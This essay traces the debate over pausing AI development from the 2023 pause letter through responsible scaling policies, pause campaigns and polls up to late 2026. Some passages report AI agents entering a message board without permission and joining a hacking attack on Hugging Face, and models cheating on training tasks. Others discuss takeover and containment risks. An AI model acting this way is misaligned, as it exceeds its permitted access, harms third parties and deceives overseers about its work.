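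Another commenter, who put the chance of disaster below 20%, thought Yudkowsky's plan made sense for someone as pessimistic as he was but was otherwise insane. The judgement depends heavily on that estimate. Suppose a strike has a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills half of humanity. The expected loss is 5% of everyone alive, so the strike saves lives on average only if the data centre would otherwise have more than a 5% chance of killing everybody. Yudkowsky would put that chance far higher. Someone who thinks AI as a whole has a 20% chance of causing extinction might put the risk from any one data centre well below 5%. People who also count future generations would accept a lower threshold, because a nuclear war would probably leave survivors.

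### How Yudkowsky had changed his mind

In 2001 Yudkowsky rejected relinquishment and hoped that a careful project would build Friendly AI first. By 2023 he had lost that hope. He no longer thought the safety work was a small job, and he saw no careful project in the lead. He said that OpenAI planned to have a future AI solve alignment and that DeepMind had no plan.

His proposal also avoided two of his old objections. He still thought a plan that needed every country's consent was impossible, so he proposed a coalition that would use force against countries that refused, much as Bostrom had suggested for nanotechnology in 2002. He also wanted the limit on training compute to fall over time, to offset the progress that he had predicted in 2001 would bring AI within reach of a lone hacker.

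However, he was hardly more hopeful about politics. He did not expect governments to adopt the policy, and wrote that he had spent twenty years trying to make sure there were other options, so his change of mind is poor evidence that a halt had become feasible. He was encouraged by friends' reports that when people outside the industry first heard about the danger, they said maybe nobody should build such an AI. Although he had feared in 2001 that a public campaign would do more harm than good, he was now writing for a mass-market magazine.

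### From Hinton's resignation to the May statement

On 1 May the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose work had made modern neural networks possible, had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He no longer thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. But he did not support the pause, and told CNN that the Chinese would keep working on AI if Americans stopped.

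At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that people on both sides of that question could sign. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders from Meta.

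| | Pause letter | Yudkowsky's article | May statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would stop | Training beyond GPT-4 | All large training runs | Nothing |
| For how long | At least six months | Indefinitely | Not applicable |
| Who would enforce it | Companies, or governments if companies refused | A coalition of states, by force if necessary | Nobody |
| Support from the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic | None | None | All three signed |

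The statement made it much harder to dismiss extinction as a fringe concern, since the people building the technology had signed it. But they had agreed only that the risk deserved attention. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that signing did not commit them to anything that might limit their options, and repeated the complaint that such warnings distracted people from propaganda and bias. Altman, who had criticised the pause letter for lacking technical detail, signed the statement even though it contained none.

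### What companies and governments did

No leading company paused. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4, and in July Musk publicly announced xAI. Peter Reiner, a signatory at the University of British Columbia, told Struckman and Kupiec he believed the letter had made companies somewhat more cautious, though he admitted nobody could know.

The nearest thing to a government halt came in Italy, where the privacy regulator made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT for most of April because of how the company handled personal data, not because of the letter. That same month, a group of members of the European Parliament responded to the letter by calling for a world summit on AI. At a US Senate hearing on 16 May, Altman proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. In July, seven American companies promised the White House that they would test their models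 before releasing them, and in October President Biden ordered developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations.

The British government held its summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration stating that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States announced institutes to test such models. Several companies agreed to give governments access to models before release, but no participant agreed to limit training.

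Governments took up parts of the letter's second list, such as oversight and the tracking of large training runs, but ignored its main demand. The European politicians said they were responding to the letter, which is good evidence that it had some effect. It is hard to say how much of the rest would have happened without the letter, because officials had also been using ChatGPT.

### Why the idea spread when it did

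Growing alarm among AI researchers does not explain the letter's timing. For AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), Grace and her colleagues contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 738 replied. The survey closed in August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT was released. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", the same as in 2016. Almost half put the chance at 10% or more, and a quarter put it at zero.

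Only 17% of those contacted replied, and the answers varied with the wording of the questions. Respondents asked about extinction or a similar disaster caused by a failure to control AI gave a median probability of 10%. The median for all such disasters caused by AI was 5%, even though that category includes the first. The figures are too rough to show the true level of risk, but they are good evidence that serious worry was common among researchers well before the letter. The share who wanted society to give safety research a higher priority had grown from 49% in 2016 to 69%.

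The 2023 survey supports the same conclusion. DailyAI reported that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similar was still 5% or a little more, and that about 70% of researchers wanted safety research to have more priority. Researchers were about as worried as before, but they expected human-level AI sooner.

New arguments don't explain the timing either. Grace's essay and lc's post had already made the case for slowing down, but few people outside the field noticed. The chip supply had been concentrated for years, and the signatories barely discussed how to enforce a halt.

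The release of ChatGPT and the race it started are the most likely prompts for the letter. Millions of people could now judge the technology, and company executives were boasting about their speed. The letter used GPT-4 as its threshold, but GPT-4's release may not have prompted it. Struckman and Kupiec report that the institute was approaching researchers weeks before publication, and GPT-4 had been out for only two weeks when the letter appeared. The decision to write it probably came before GPT-4's release, while Microsoft and Google were rushing out their chatbots.

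Famous names helped spread the letter, but Musk had also signed the institute's letters in 2015, when the public had no product like ChatGPT to try. Those letters drew wide coverage without making a halt to AI a mainstream proposal.

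## Would a pause reduce the risk? The dispute since 2023

In September 2023, when the six-month pause the letter asked for would have ended, the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether to pause AI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, and its donors have paid for much of AI safety research. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* reported that everyone in the debate thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what "pause" meant, whether one was possible and whether it would help. They came closer to agreeing on what a successful pause would include. Governments would ban models above some limit, such as the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, and either leave smaller models alone or regulate them much as they regulate medicines.

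### Safety research without new models

In *AI pause will likely backfire*, EleutherAI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) argued against a pause. She reasoned that engineers make complicated things safe by trying them, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. A pause would confine alignment researchers to GPT-4 and weaker models, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. She treated the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as an accidental trial of a pause. Researchers then had no capable models to study, so they produced mostly theory, which she thought had done little good and perhaps some harm.

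Belrose also expected good results if the experiments continued, because developers can read and change every number in a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. She expected training to weaken any secret plan to kill people, since such a plan does not improve a model's scores in training.

Later models have supported Belrose's first argument and weakened her second. Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents got onto a message board they had no permission to use and exchanged some 70,000 messages, and that around 700 of them then joined an attack on the software company Hugging Face. Nobody could have studied such behaviour in GPT-4. But OpenAI also reported that its models had repeatedly cheated on tasks during training. Cheating that the grader misses raises a model's score, so training can reinforce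 it, and Belrose's second argument covers only misbehaviour that doesn't raise the score.

Supporters of a pause can answer that a ban on training stronger models would still allow research on the strongest existing ones. Those were chatbots in 2023 and are now agents that can break into computers. The objection has therefore weakened with each generation of models, though it would become stronger again if the next generation failed in entirely new ways.

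### Work that moves elsewhere

Belrose expected a realistic pause to cover only some Western countries. Illegal laboratories there would rent chips abroad, the least cautious researchers would go to work for foreign companies, and other governments would try to get ahead. As those governments caught up, politicians in the pausing countries would come under pressure to lift the pause all at once.

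A pause that covered every country able to train frontier models would avoid most of this. Many supporters wanted such a pause in 2023. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, agreed with David Manheim that the goal should be a multilateral agreement covering countries and international companies.

Others would accept a partial pause as a first step. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. This fallback limits the damage if the talks fail. However, a lead of a few months leaves little time to negotiate a treaty.

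### Overhang

If governments froze the training of stronger models for five years while chips and software kept improving, AI capability would stay flat and then jump when the freeze ended. Developers could by then buy more computing power for the same money and use it more efficiently. These improvements, unused during the freeze, are called the overhang. The jump would not necessarily take developers further than they would have got without a pause, but they would skip the models in between.

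Belrose thought almost all the risk of catastrophe came from jumps of this kind. When progress is gradual, developers can use well-tested AIs to help align slightly stronger ones, and they have time to correct mistakes. She assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, so a dollar would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty.

Her figures leave out improvements in algorithms, which make a much larger difference. The table uses growth rates from Epoch AI and from Ho and colleagues to show how much more a training run of fixed cost would achieve after a five-year pause.

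| What continues during the pause | Gain after five years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | None |
| Cheaper chips, at Belrose's rate | 4-fold |
| Cheaper chips, at the recent rate of 49% a year | 7-fold |
| The same, with algorithms improving threefold a year | 1,800-fold |
| The same, with algorithms improving sixfold a year | 57,000-fold |

The training compute of frontier models has been growing fivefold a year, so the 16-fold gain that worried Belrose amounts to less than two years of ordinary growth. A pause that let companies keep improving their methods could end in a far sharper jump.

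Overhang is therefore a strong objection to a pause that stops only large training runs, like the one in the 2023 letter. It is much weaker if governments also limit chips, because less new hardware would pile up and researchers short of chips for experiments would find fewer new methods. Governments could also raise the limit in steps when the pause ended. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof recommends moving slowly through "critical windows", the ranges of capability in which work on reducing risk achieves the most. Belrose had already argued that even a gradual exit would be faster than normal progress, and that politicians would probably botch it.

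In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) describes a worse possibility, in which a pause lasts until people can run superintelligence on consumer hardware, by which point nobody could govern it.

### Pauses that never end

Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, thought there was a real possibility that a pause would last indefinitely. He argued that campaigning for an unspecified "pause" made this more likely, and that an indefinite pause would probably do more harm than good. Some moratoriums end quickly, such as the geneticists' halt of 1974, but others become permanent bans. For example, in 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had a way to dispose of their most dangerous waste permanently, and the government still has none in operation.

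The pseudonymous essay *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, November 2026) argues that recent progress depends on a surge of investment, and that a pause would frighten investors away and make it difficult to restart.

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds this fear baffling. She compares it to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If AI is so valuable, she argues, people will not forget about it for ever. This is a good answer to the fear of a permanent pause, but not to the fear of one lasting several decades, because people can delay a technology without forgetting its value. Whether a delay of decades would be a disaster depends partly on whether you count people who are not yet born.

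### Delayed cures and the best time to launch

About 170,000 people die every day. If a safe superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, each year of delay would mean about 60 million more deaths. Max More made a similar objection to relinquishment in 2000, and Bostrom has since worked it out mathematically. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

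His paper considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that safe superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it now has a probability *x* of killing everyone, the launch lengthens the average life as long as 1,400(1 − *x*) is more than 40, which means *x* must be below 97%. The threshold is this high mostly because of the 1,400-year life expectancy. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

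That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom's later models allow people to wait while safety improves. In a simplified version, let *P* be the risk of disaster at launch, *g* the fraction by which it falls each year, and *m* the share of people who die each year. Waiting reduces the risk at a rate of *gP*, but people who would have survived the launch die in the meantime, at a rate of *m*(1 − *P*). So waiting is worthwhile as long as *gP* is greater than *m*(1 − *P*). With a starting risk of 50%, the best waits are as follows.

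| Yearly loss from waiting | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (Bostrom's death rate) | No wait | 9 years | 4 years |
| 0.75% (actual death rate) | 16 years | 19 years | 6 years |
| 0.1% (other existential disasters) | 170 years | 38 years | 8 years |

The first row is consistent with Bostrom's findings. In most of his scenarios, the best delay is less than ten years, and if safety improves very slowly, it is often best to launch immediately because waiting adds so little safety.

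But his death rate is too high for this purpose. He spreads 40 years of remaining life evenly, which implies that 2.5% of people die each year. Most people are young, and few of them will die soon. The second row uses the actual rate, which is about 0.75% according to Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. With that rate, the middle wait doubles. The true answer lies between the two rows, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

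The third row is for people who care mainly about humanity's long-term future. For them, waiting is risky because an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war could ruin that future first. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, suggests a risk of about 0.1% a year. He calls it "morally glaring" to ignore future generations and thinks an ideally coordinated world would delay superintelligence by at least several years. He also warns against demanding near-certainty before restarting, because the other dangers continue during the wait.

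Bostrom wrote in a LessWrong reply to readers of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* that he would not argue that counting only present people is the correct stance. In 2003 he had shown that very long delays can be best if future people count. This did not satisfy the mathematician Olle Häggström, who described the new paper in *Full speed ahead* as a case for accelerationism, which he found abhorrent in the present circumstances.

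The paper also supports pausing once developers have AGI. Bostrom expects safety research to advance very fast for weeks or months after that point, and quite fast for another year or so, because researchers can examine the real system and use it to help them. In many of his scenarios it is best to pause then for a few months or years, and sometimes to hurry to reach that point. Such a pause works only if developers recognise when they have AGI, can keep the system contained, and have no rival close enough to force them to continue.

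### Power over the halt

Belrose also feared that a global authority strong enough to enforce a pause could become a permanent tyranny, which she considered an existential catastrophe in itself. Max Hodak, a cofounder of the brain implant company Neuralink, raised a similar objection at a DealBook conference panel in November 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that after Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called for a pause, Hodak said a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state".

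Carlsmith shares some of this worry but argues that enforcing a limit is different from controlling the technology. American aviation regulators certify aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could similarly approve or forbid training runs. Such regulation is much harder between countries. To show that its next model was safe, the United States might have to reveal its methods to international inspectors, and it would expect those methods to reach China. Governments might then merge their projects into one, or a single country might use its own advanced AI to hold everyone else back, and either outcome would concentrate power.

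The longer a halt lasts, the more surveillance it needs. Inspectors could begin with large data centres, but as dangerous training runs came to need less computing power, they would have to watch small companies and individual researchers too. Hodak's objection is therefore much stronger against a thirty-year halt than against a three-year one.

A race also concentrates power. Whoever builds a controllable superintelligence first might be able to dominate everyone else, and a pause would give other countries and institutions time to prepare checks on that power. Carlsmith does not claim to know which danger is greater.

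### Option value and "Pause to do what?"

A pause has what economists call option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open while you learn more, because society can resume AI development later but cannot reverse extinction. Barnett's argument weakens this claim, because a pause that becomes a ban also closes an option. But the option to stop can disappear too. *The Closing Window* (2026), from Yudkowsky's institute, examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use that ability.

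Many people in the field would rather save a pause for later, when the models are more dangerous and more useful for safety research. Grace (2026) replies in *AI pause* that nobody can stop at exactly the right moment. She also thinks one pause would make the next easier, because the mechanisms for pausing would already exist and people would no longer believe that stopping was impossible.

Some of her readers were not persuaded. One pointed out that the lockdowns of 2020 may have made people less willing to accept restrictions in the next pandemic. Another gave an early pause about even odds of making a later one more likely. Bostrom likewise warns that people who come to see an early pause as pointless may refuse a necessary one later.

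In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that pausing right then would increase the risk of an AI takeover, Tech Times UK reports. He was answering Senator Bernie Sanders, who had quoted Patel's description of the July hacking incident while calling for an immediate pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence. "Pause to do what?" Patel asked. He said he would support a pause to make sure that the AIs about to start an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build better AIs, were well monitored, aligned, and capable enough to align their successors.

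Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, gave one answer on Patel's podcast two months later. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises his view that companies should pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, China could steal a superintelligence partway through the intelligence explosion, and American companies could no longer risk slowing down even if they saw their models going wrong. Security experts can test whether companies are ready to end this pause by attacking their defences, but nobody has an equally convincing test for alignment.

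Christiano thought there was a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government would exist within a year. That forecast also makes it harder to justify waiting.

### Responsible scaling policies

In 2023 some people tried to use tests to decide when to pause. ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy, and Anthropic published the first one that September. A company with such a policy commits to pause under certain conditions, in four steps.

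1. It names a dangerous capability, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon.
2. It tests its models for early signs of that capability as they grow stronger.
3. It decides in advance which safeguards the capability would require, such as better protection against theft and filters that block dangerous requests.
4. If a model is about to reach the threshold and the safeguards are not ready, the company stops until they are.

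Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, a system based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. It promised to repeat its tests at least once for every fourfold increase in effective training compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as extra chips.

Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of the funder Open Philanthropy, became the best-known defender of these policies. In *We're not ready* (Karnofsky, 2023), he wrote that he usually thinks technological progress is good and worries about it are overblown, but that AI is a big exception. He would have chosen to pause AI worldwide, but since the choice was not his, he saw responsible scaling as a compromise. People who thought the danger was distant could accept it because it would not constrain them until a test showed otherwise, and governments could later turn the promises into law. He also disclosed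 that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Critics replied that the policies gave companies permission to keep racing. Each company chose its own thresholds, ran or commissioned its own tests, judged whether its safeguards were good enough, and could rewrite the policy. Simeon Campos, who founded the nonprofit SaferAI, complained that the policies did not define how much risk was acceptable, and that even the name "responsible scaling" implied scaling would continue. He preferred to call them voluntary safety commitments. Anthropic also published its first policy before writing the safeguards for the higher levels.

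### From Seoul to Anthropic's retreat

The idea spread quickly. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, agreed to set thresholds beyond which risks would be intolerable. They promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish their policies by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. About a dozen companies had done so by that spring, but there was no penalty for those that had not.

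In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the biological weapons threshold, so it switched on the required safeguards and released the model. The policy worked as its designers intended, in that the prospect of crossing a threshold led the company to build protections in advance. But because the safeguards were ready, the episode did not test whether Anthropic would stop.

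By then, AI companies were adding escape clauses to their safety commitments. Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without comparable ones. OpenAI announced a similar exception in April 2025. Commitments with such exceptions protect the public least in a close race against a careless competitor, which is when protection is most needed.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to a unilateral pause. It argued that if one developer stopped while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. Anthropic also said that tests were too imprecise to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that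 one company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, and that governments had been slow to act. In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises regular public reports on risk. The policy still provides for a delay if Anthropic believes it is leading the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe.

The critics had been right that a company could withdraw the promise when it became burdensome. Anthropic's main reason for withdrawing it was not new. Scott Alexander had made the same argument in 2022, and the company already had powerful rivals when it wrote the first policy. Karnofsky hoped governments would make the promises binding, which has only partly happened. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but they choose what goes into it.

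Anthropic's remaining statements about pausing are looser. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026, as quoted by Lifland, that pausing AI development was both infeasible and undesirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. That condition depends on the company's own judgement, and outsiders have no test they could apply. A protest organiser who commented on Grace's essay quoted another statement, in which Anthropic expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers verifiably did the same. That pause would depend on what rivals do, whereas in 2023 the condition was how dangerous Anthropic's own models were.

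If every company waits for the others to pause, none will. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, therefore wants a leading company to go first. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), he proposes that it stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. He argues that a company can easily define a pause in terms of its own teams and projects. A promise to pause when others do would instead require it to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies seldom do.

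## Campaigns to stop AI since 2023

Irving's plan depends on one company stopping voluntarily. Most campaigners who organised after the March 2023 letter did not expect any company to do this, and turned to governments and the public instead. Four organisations have led the campaign.

| Organisation | Demand | How it hopes to succeed | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A worldwide pause until AI is safe and under democratic control | Public pressure for a treaty | Lawful protest and lobbying |
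| Stop AI | A permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence | Attention from civil disobedience | Blockades and a hunger strike |
| ControlAI | A ban on superintelligence | Lawmakers who understand the danger | Private briefings, draft laws, emails from supporters |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | A worldwide halt to frontier AI | Governments that accept the whole argument | A book, interviews and treaty research |

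### PauseAI's treaty

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, according to the unofficial Longterm Wiki. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* explains that the group does not expect any single company or country to pause, because rivals are racing each other. The group wants a treaty and cites the bans on blinding lasers and ozone-destroying chemicals as precedents. Those cases were easier because armies had hardly used the lasers and manufacturers could find substitutes for the chemicals.

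PauseAI (2024) proposed that every member of the United Nations sign the treaty and that an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency approve large training runs. Nobody could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 without a guarantee of its safety. A model would count as more powerful if it had more than 10^12 parameters, used more than 10^25 operations in training, or seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. This definition is much clearer than the one in the 2023 letter. However, outside analysts estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, so GPT-4 itself would have exceeded the limit on operations.

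PauseAI accepts that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case it would never allow such training. It also expects that people will eventually be able to train dangerous models on home computers. To prepare for this, it suggests limiting the publication of more efficient training methods, and perhaps progress in chips. The 2023 letter proposed nothing so drastic, but the limit on publication is close to what Bill Joy wanted in 2000.

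### Stop AI's blockades

Stop AI's interim leader, Matthew Hall, told KALW (*Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, 2025) that the group was nonviolent and wanted a permanent global ban on developing superintelligence. Such a ban would stay in place regardless of what researchers discovered about safety.

Members of Stop AI blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters several times between October 2024 and February 2025. One of them claimed a "right of necessity" to act against an imminent threat to people's lives, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. American courts sometimes excuse a minor crime that prevents a greater and immediate harm, if the defendant had no lawful alternative. This is difficult to show if nobody can say when the harm would occur and the defendant could lobby Congress instead.

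A court postponed the trial of three Stop AI members, which was due to begin in November 2025. Particle.news' *OpenAI Protest Leader Jailed as Stop AI Trial Delayed in San Francisco* reported that one of them missed a hearing on 21 November, and that OpenAI locked down its offices the same day after threats that the authorities linked to him. In Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, another defendant, Wynd Kaufmyn, said she was willing to go to jail if it helped spread the group's warnings. The San Francisco District Attorney announced that a jury convicted her in June 2026 of trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse.

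### ControlAI's lobbying

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by ControlAI's founder Andrea Miotti and three colleagues, sets out the organization's plan. Countries would prevent superintelligence for about 20 years, partly by forbidding AIs that improve other AIs or can break out of the systems that contain them. They would build international institutions during that time, and only afterward develop more powerful AI under human control.

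ControlAI's main method is to email lawmakers it does not know and ask for a meeting. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* counted 125 supporters among British lawmakers by 5 May 2026, from more than 160 meetings. Ninety-three sat in Westminster, about 6% of the two houses, and the rest sat in the devolved legislatures. The group's ordinary supporters had also sent over 10,000 emails, which won an estimated five to ten of the signatures. A meeting is therefore far more productive than one of these emails, since each signature took more than a thousand of them.

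The number of lawmakers who have signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* overstates support for a halt, because the statement does not include a ban. Signatories agree that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security" and that Britain should have binding regulation of the most powerful systems. The group's draft bill does include a ban, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that private members' bills like this one very rarely become law.

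One supporter, the former defence secretary Des Browne, has called for an outright ban. Browne (2026) argues that no state has an interest in a technology nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit it. A government that expects to control superintelligence would not share that interest in prohibition.

### Why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute changed course

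In January 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research and seek an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI was formerly the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky wrote the fullest early case against relinquishment.

MIRI had changed direction before. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, it recalled that its founders set out in 2000 to build such an AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that its latest research programme had "largely failed".

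MIRI gave two main reasons for the new strategy. First, it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. Second, GPT-4 and its predecessor had impressed some staff more than they expected, and they now thought that people might need few or no new ideas to build an AI able to destroy the world. In an internal poll in autumn 2023, the median researcher expected AGI within nine years. Yudkowsky and Soares went further, believing that humanity should not attempt alignment until people had found ways to make themselves more intelligent.

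MIRI had also found outsiders easier to persuade than it expected. Yudkowsky's article was TIME's most visited page for a week, and prominent scientists and company heads were talking about extinction. MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended a US Senate forum that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe.

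MIRI still considered the difficulties of a treaty obvious and thought its policy work "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan looked worse. In 2008 Yudkowsky had preferred technical research because raising money was vastly easier than changing world politics. By 2024, after two decades of raising money and doing that research, the institute no longer believed this would be enough. Some senators have asked about extinction, but they have not agreed to any halt. MIRI's reversal is therefore better evidence about alignment research than about treaties, and even on alignment research it mostly reflects one institute's experience.

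Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, dissented in a footnote. She thought MIRI's real strength was research and wanted to aim it at regulators, government scientists and decision makers inside AI companies. She expected them to be more useful than new laws over the next one to three years. A reader worried that if alignment later appeared to make progress, MIRI would lose the credibility to warn about anything else. Someone replied that if MIRI was wrong about alignment, people should trust it less.

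MIRI proposed that governments not yet willing to stop AI development build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical controls they would need to stop it later. By the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) considered extinction extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier research.

### The book and the hunger strikes

In a communications plan under the heading "Shut it Down", MIRI (2024) rejected several people's advice to be more diplomatic. It argued that other groups were already bargaining for small gains, and that legislators would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that superintelligence would kill their own children. The plan included a short book for general readers.

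Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. They argue that developers grow AIs by training and cannot choose what the AIs will want. Evolution favored ancestors who ate energy-rich food, for example, but their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but has almost no calories. They argue that an AI much more intelligent than people could pursue equally unforeseen aims, and that humanity would have only one attempt to get those aims right. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

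The book reached the New York Times bestseller list, and the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the security expert Bruce Schneier endorsed it. Reviewers were divided. In the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier objected that the argument depends on a sudden leap in AI capability, which the authors hardly defend. The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar objection, and added that an AI with somewhat wrong aims might not want to take over. If progress is gradual, developers can learn from the failures of weaker systems, as Belrose had argued in 2023. The critics and the authors therefore disagree mostly about how much the first dangerous system will differ from the safe one just before it.

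Two hunger strikes were under way when the book came out. On 2 September Guido Reichstadter of Stop AI had begun fasting outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand that the company stop its work, and he continued for about a month. Michaël Trazzi, soon joined by Denys Sheremet, fasted outside Google DeepMind in London. They wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies did the same. Trazzi stopped after a week for medical reasons, and Sheremet stopped after 16 days. Neither company agreed to the strikers' demands.

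DeepMind could have met the London demand with very little sacrifice, so the demand is more useful for testing a company's sincerity than for slowing AI development.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that governments would not lift until most scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported going ahead.

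| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What would stop | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence |
| When it would apply | Immediately | At a point the signatories did not define |
| How it would end | After at least six months | With scientific consensus and public consent |

Under the statement, the ban would last until AI companies had convinced both scientists and voters, which was a stricter condition for ending the halt than the letter's. But the statement was much looser about how the halt would begin. A company could have signed it and kept training stronger models on the grounds that none was superintelligent yet. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, complained that nobody could turn the statement into policy.

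That looseness helped attract an unusually broad group. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, did not sign this one.

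### What the polls asked

PauseAI has cited polls in which 64% to 69% of Americans supported a pause. The 69% figure comes from an April 2023 YouGov survey. Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked about a pause that same spring and found much less support. Later polls often came from campaigners, including ControlAI and the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation. The Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported ControlAI's British results. Gallup ran a poll in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants the United States to stay ahead in AI.

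| Sponsor and date | Sample | What the question offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | About 20,800 US adults | A six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development" | 69% in favour |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | About 2,400 US adults | A pause on AI research, with a neutral answer allowed | 51% in favour, 25% against |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | About 1,000 US voters | Slowing AI down or speeding it up | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
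| ControlAI, 2023 | British public | Preventing AI from exceeding human capabilities | 74% in favour |
| ControlAI, 2023 | British public | A global ban on AI smarter than humans | 60% in favour |
| Gallup, 2025 | About 3,100 US adults | Safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or faster development with fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, to develop superhuman AI | 64% only once proven safe, or never |

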